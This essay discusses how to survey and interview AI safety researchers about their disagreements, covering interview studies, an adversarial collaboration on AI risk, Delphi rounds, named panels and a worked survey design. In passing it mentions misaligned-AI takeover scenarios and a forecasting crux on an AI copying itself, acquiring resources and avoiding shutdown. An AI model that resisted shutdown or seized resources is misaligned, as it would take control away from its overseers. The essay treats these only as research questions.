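A survey team may also find camps only by comparing answers to different questions. Suppose half of a field wants AI to slow down, and half thinks policy work deserves money more than technical research does. If the two views are unrelated, about 25 researchers in 100 will hold both. If 45 hold both and 45 hold neither, the correlation is 0.8 and the field has two camps, although each question splits 50–50. With many questions, a computer can sort respondents into clusters, but it will produce clusters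 even from random answers. The team should run the same program on shuffled answers and check that the real clusters are much clearer.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found broad consensus in a panel of distinguished economists, particularly on questions with a large literature, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. But their starting definition of consensus was generous. On whether the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least 1%, 41% were uncertain, 37% disagreed and 17% strongly disagreed. This counted as consensus because nobody agreed that the policies would do so. Alignment strategy has a much smaller literature than most of economics, so there is less reason to expect consensus on it.

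A survey can also ask how confident people are, but weighting the answers by confidence is risky. If 60 researchers oppose a policy with a confidence of 4 out of 10, and 40 support it with a confidence of 8, weighting raises support from 40% to 57%. In 7,024 votes by economists on the same panel, pstblog (2016) found that those who strongly agreed or disagreed tended to be more confident. Weighting would therefore give more influence to people with the strongest views.

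A funder also needs to know whether people disagree about facts or about values. *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* reports surveys of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates of relevant economic quantities. Two safety researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, yet one might oppose a pause because it would delay new medicines. Better evidence about the risk might not change that researcher's mind, so a survey should ask separately what people expect, what they value and what they would do.

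### What interviews add

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports more opposition to standard views than expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might think. AI has changed so much since then that the experts' forecasts are out of date, but the interviews still show what a questionnaire can miss.

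McLean defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Participants often objected to this definition, proposed another and answered using that instead. In a questionnaire, the same people might have entered a date without revealing that they had a different event in mind. McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Answers included being too insular, relying too heavily on theory, helping the leading AI companies and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. A multiple-choice question might have left some of these out.

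Interviews are poor at measuring how common a view is. Seven of the 17 participants at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. McLean warns that the other eight can't be counted as opponents, because not every interview covered every subject. The share who accepted the story could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 88%. Many participants also criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was in the sample to reply.

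For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

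The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher said that leaders raised worries about this automation themselves and encouraged staff to think about them, while a PhD student said that anyone who voiced such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If both accounts are typical, worried academics and sceptical company employees each have a reason to keep quiet, and public debate will make the two groups look further apart than they are.

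In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) lists three explanations participants gave for the divide: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers have watched progress beat expectations from close up, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. A funder should give company researchers' forecasts more weight if the second explanation is right and less if the third is. People who have changed jobs could help distinguish between these explanations, since views that come from an employer's incentives should fade after someone leaves. The four former company researchers had mixed views, but four is too few to settle the question.

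The divide itself is also uncertain. If six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. Field and colleagues deliberately sought people with contrary views. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it makes the percentages hard to apply to anyone else. Only two participants worked at nonprofits, so the study provides little evidence about safety researchers outside companies.

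Turning conversations into numbers adds another source of error. Field developed the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. But in the body of the paper, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six others gave mixed answers. Having two people sort the transcripts independently would show how much such counts depend on who sorts them.

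The most useful interview question for a funder may be what would change participants' minds. Twenty-two transcripts include an answer. Participants mentioned, for instance, an AI that could write 10,000 correct lines of code, or one that could train a model by itself. Field writes that AI has since passed some of these milestones. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. But participants were promised in the consent form that even the anonymised transcripts would be deleted once the research was complete, so a later team might have only the published quotations to compare with.

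### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Interviewers usually hear each side separately, but in an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates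 of the risk.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within about 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

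The groups' estimates barely converged, and some of the changes were unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which did not count as an existential catastrophe if enough people and economic activity survived, so the lower estimate did not necessarily mean that this participant was less worried.

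In a final survey, both groups summarised each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The last row of the table suggests that they disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it eventually would. They also disagreed about how many AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

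Events before 2030 explained little of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between typical members of the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

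This reduction is small partly because of how probabilities work. Let *p* be someone's present estimate of the risk, *c* the chance they give to a crux event, *p*₁ their estimate if the event happens and *p*₀ their estimate if it doesn't. To be consistent,

*p* = *c**p*₁ + (1 − *c*)*p*₀

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that raises the estimate to 1%. A concerned participant's estimate can change by more percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might give a crux event a 20% chance, and expect to lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't.

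The debate also showed that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Ten participants thought that a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. A survey that asked only whether participants expected rapid growth would have missed this disagreement.

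Participants weren't always good at predicting what would change their minds, so answers to that question are better treated as leads for research than as commitments. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because of policymakers' new interest in AI. They also considered how their estimates would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, this was one of the events that would have raised their estimates most. After about an hour's thought, the median participant expected to lower theirs, perhaps because such incidents might provoke a strong response, although individual estimates ranged from 6% to 90%.

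The project can't show how common either view is, because the institute chose participants for their disagreement. It looked for sceptics below 1% and concerned people it expected to be above 10%, so it left out people near 5%, the median among AI authors. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

Modest results are not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. A funder should therefore pay for an adversarial collaboration to find out which evidence is worth gathering, rather than in the hope that the two sides will agree.

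### Delphi rounds and named panels

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, tries to combine debate with anonymity. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, so nobody has to speak first. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. A junior researcher can challenge a famous one without either knowing who the other is.

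But seeing the group's answer may pull people towards it even if they have learned nothing. Suppose a field has two equal camps at −2 and +2, and everyone moves a third of the way towards the average in each round. After three rounds the camps are at −0.6 and +0.6. The final report would describe a moderate field with mild disagreements, though no one had offered a new argument.

An organiser can measure this pull by sending a random half of the experts only the reasons, and sending the other half the average as well. If the second half converges much more, the average caused the extra convergence. The organiser should also publish the first-round answers, which are the best record of what people thought before they saw the group's view. In a small field, the organiser would also have to paraphrase the reasons to hide who wrote them.

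Named panels make experts answer for their views in public. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls over 80 economists in the United States and Europe. It asks them whether they agree with a statement, how strongly and with what confidence (*US Economic Experts Panel*). They can add comments, and readers can look up how each economist voted. To reduce vagueness, the center has since September 2022 used only two words to describe the size of effects in its statements, "substantial" and "measurable", each with a fixed meaning. A panel of safety researchers could fix the meaning of "pause" in the same way.

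When the American panel began, its founders argued that about 40 opinions were enough if the sample was representative (quoted in The Dangerous Economist, 2011). Forty people drawn at random would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But the founders picked the members for their distinction and for variety in politics, age and region, so even that margin isn't guaranteed.

Economists on the panel can also be frank with little risk to their careers. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes them all as senior faculty at elite universities, and most presumably have jobs that are hard to lose. A safety researcher at an AI company lacks that security, so a named panel would attract people with secure positions and those whose employers like their views. In a series of surveys on the economic outlook during COVID-19, the Clark Center listed the experts who took part but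 kept their individual answers anonymous. That approach would suit AI safety better, since readers could judge who was on the panel without learning who said what.

### A survey of 300 researchers

These methods work best together. The following design is for an imaginary field of 300 safety researchers, 100 at laboratories and 200 at nonprofits. Half of the laboratory staff answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer favour a certain policy. Among nonprofit staff, 90% answer, and 30% of those favour it.

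| Group | Researchers | Answers | In favour | Share in favour | Researchers each answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 2.00 |
| Nonprofits | 200 | 180 | 54 | 30% | 1.11 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 300 | 230 | 84 | 37% | |
| Everyone, weighted | 300 | 230 | | 40% | |

The raw figure is too low because laboratory staff make up a third of the field but only 22% of respondents. To correct this, the survey team multiplies each group's result by its share of the field:

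(100/300) × 60% + (200/300) × 30% = 40%

Weighting assumes that within each group, people who didn't answer resemble those who did. If 80% of the 50 laboratory employees who didn't reply favoured the policy, the true figure would be 43%. If only 40% did, it would be 37%, and the raw figure would happen to be right. Whatever the 70 researchers who didn't reply think of the policy, the true figure must be between 28% and 51%.

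The team should also publish the two groups' results separately, because the 40% figure describes neither group. Employer type accounts for only about 8% of the total variance in answers, since each group is itself divided, so the 30-point gap doesn't mean that the dispute is mainly between laboratories and nonprofits. A funder who invited one person from each group to a debate would miss most of the disagreement.

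Before the survey, the team could interview about ten researchers with different views to find out which questions matter and how people understand them. It could then publish the questionnaire and a plan for analysing the answers before anyone responds. Critics could object to the wording before they knew the result, and the team couldn't later redefine "safety researcher" to get a better headline. Early publication also gives campaigners time to tell their allies how to answer, so publishing a week or two before the survey opens is probably better than publishing several months before.

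An outside host would collect the answers, using the technical protections that let it check eligibility without learning who gave which answer. Respondents would state their own view and how strongly they hold it, then estimate what share of laboratory staff and of nonprofit staff favour the policy. Suppose their average guess for the whole field is 20%. True support would be at least 28% even if none of the 70 researchers who didn't answer favoured the policy, so respondents would be underestimating it. AE Studio's survey used volunteers from one website, so it couldn't rule out that a gap between estimated and measured support came from who chose to respond.

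To test for preference falsification, the team could give a random half of each group a named version of the survey, with answers that colleagues can see. With 115 respondents in each half, the difference between versions would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Among the 50 laboratory respondents, it would have to exceed about 27 points. Some people would refuse the named version, so the team would have to treat refusals as a result too.

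A safer alternative, which puts nobody's job at risk, is to keep all answers anonymous and ask respondents whether they would state their view publicly. Suppose 30% of the 84 supporters say yes, compared with 60% of the 146 opponents. If everyone did as they said, about 25 supporters and 88 opponents would speak, and the policy would seem to have 22% support in public debate instead of 37% among respondents. The question is hypothetical, so respondents might not act as they say, which is also a weakness of the imagined train journeys in research on the spiral of silence.

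The team would repeat the survey, perhaps every six months, with the main questions unchanged. Panels can easily neglect repeat questions in favour of new topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, runs monthly survey waves, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LEAP began in summer 2025 but did not ask for updates to any of its original questions until its eighth wave, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

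In a growing field, the team would also need to separate changes of mind from changes in membership. If 60 newcomers joined the 300 researchers and 70% of them favoured the policy, overall support would rise from 40% to 45% without anyone changing their mind. Respondents could enter the same self-chosen private code each time, which would let the host link each person's answers without a name. Linked answers reveal more about a person than a single form, so the host would have to protect them more carefully.

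At the end of the survey, respondents could volunteer for an interview through a separate form. The team could then pair supporters with opponents for a short adversarial collaboration. Their conversations would show why people hold the views counted in the survey.

### Who should ask the questions

When a funder asks grantees about the research agenda it favours, or a laboratory asks staff about its safety plan, it creates some of the pressure to agree that it wants to measure. Such surveys are least trustworthy on the questions where the organiser has the most at stake, but they can still show which meetings waste time or whether grant payments arrive late.

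Another weakness of internal surveys is that the organiser decides who sees the results. A laboratory could publish a survey in which 80% of staff expressed confidence in its plan and withhold one in which 30% did. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to an internal figure unless the laboratory committed, before running the survey, to publish the results.

Moving the survey elsewhere reduces these conflicts but doesn't remove them. FAR.AI, where McLean published, does AI safety research itself. A programme that trains safety researchers paid for Field and colleagues' interviews, and some participants came through connections made there. A university has less at stake, but academic participants in those interviews described pressure to be sceptical. Field proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, run a standing programme of anonymised interviews with researchers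 at the top companies. Officials could then learn what researchers expect, separately from what their companies say in public. But researchers would have a new reason to be careful if they thought an honest answer might lead the government to restrict their employer's models.

It is probably best to divide the work. A committee would agree on the questions, and its members would include a campaigner for a pause, a sceptic about catastrophic risk, and people who have worked at laboratories and nonprofits. A university outside the field would collect the answers. Several funders would pay in advance, with no right to see individual answers or delay publication. Laboratories would supply only their headcounts and a written promise that staff may take part. But executives shouldn't urge staff to answer, because that could seem like pressure.

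### Would publishing the results make researchers defer?

Even a well-run survey could do harm if researchers started copying the opinions it reports. A newcomer who reads that 70% of the field favours one agenda may adopt it without studying the alternatives, and the next survey will then count that copied opinion as support. If publication raised the correlation between researchers' errors from 0.1 to 0.2, the 230 answers would hold only as much information as about five independent ones, instead of ten. A minority research agenda could also lose its funding because a published survey showed that it was unpopular.

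The adversarial collaboration suggests that this worry is reasonable. For the concerned participants, alignment researchers changing their minds about the risk would be one of the most informative events. For the median sceptic it would be uninformative, and sceptics cared much more about whether superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. This is sensible if the people who changed their minds had looked at new evidence, but not if they had only read the last survey.

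Without a survey, though, researchers would still defer to what they think others believe, judging from prominent posts, conversations and open letters. Alignment researchers have already misjudged their colleagues' views on several questions. Outsiders can be wrong about a profession too. According to a World Economic Forum essay (2014), economists agree on many important issues, although people generally think they rarely agree on anything. Publishing survey results can also protect a minority, since a researcher who thought she was alone may discover that 15% of her colleagues share her doubts.

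A survey team can reduce the harm by publishing the whole distribution with the main reasons on each side, and leaving the average out of the headline. It can also ask respondents for two estimates, as some forecasters already give. The first is what they would conclude from the arguments and evidence they have examined themselves, and the second is what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. McLean asked interviewees for the first kind. If first estimates stay widely spread from one wave to the next while second estimates converge, researchers are deferring more but still thinking for themselves. If first estimates also converge and respondents can't point to new evidence, the team should consider waiting longer before it publishes the next results.
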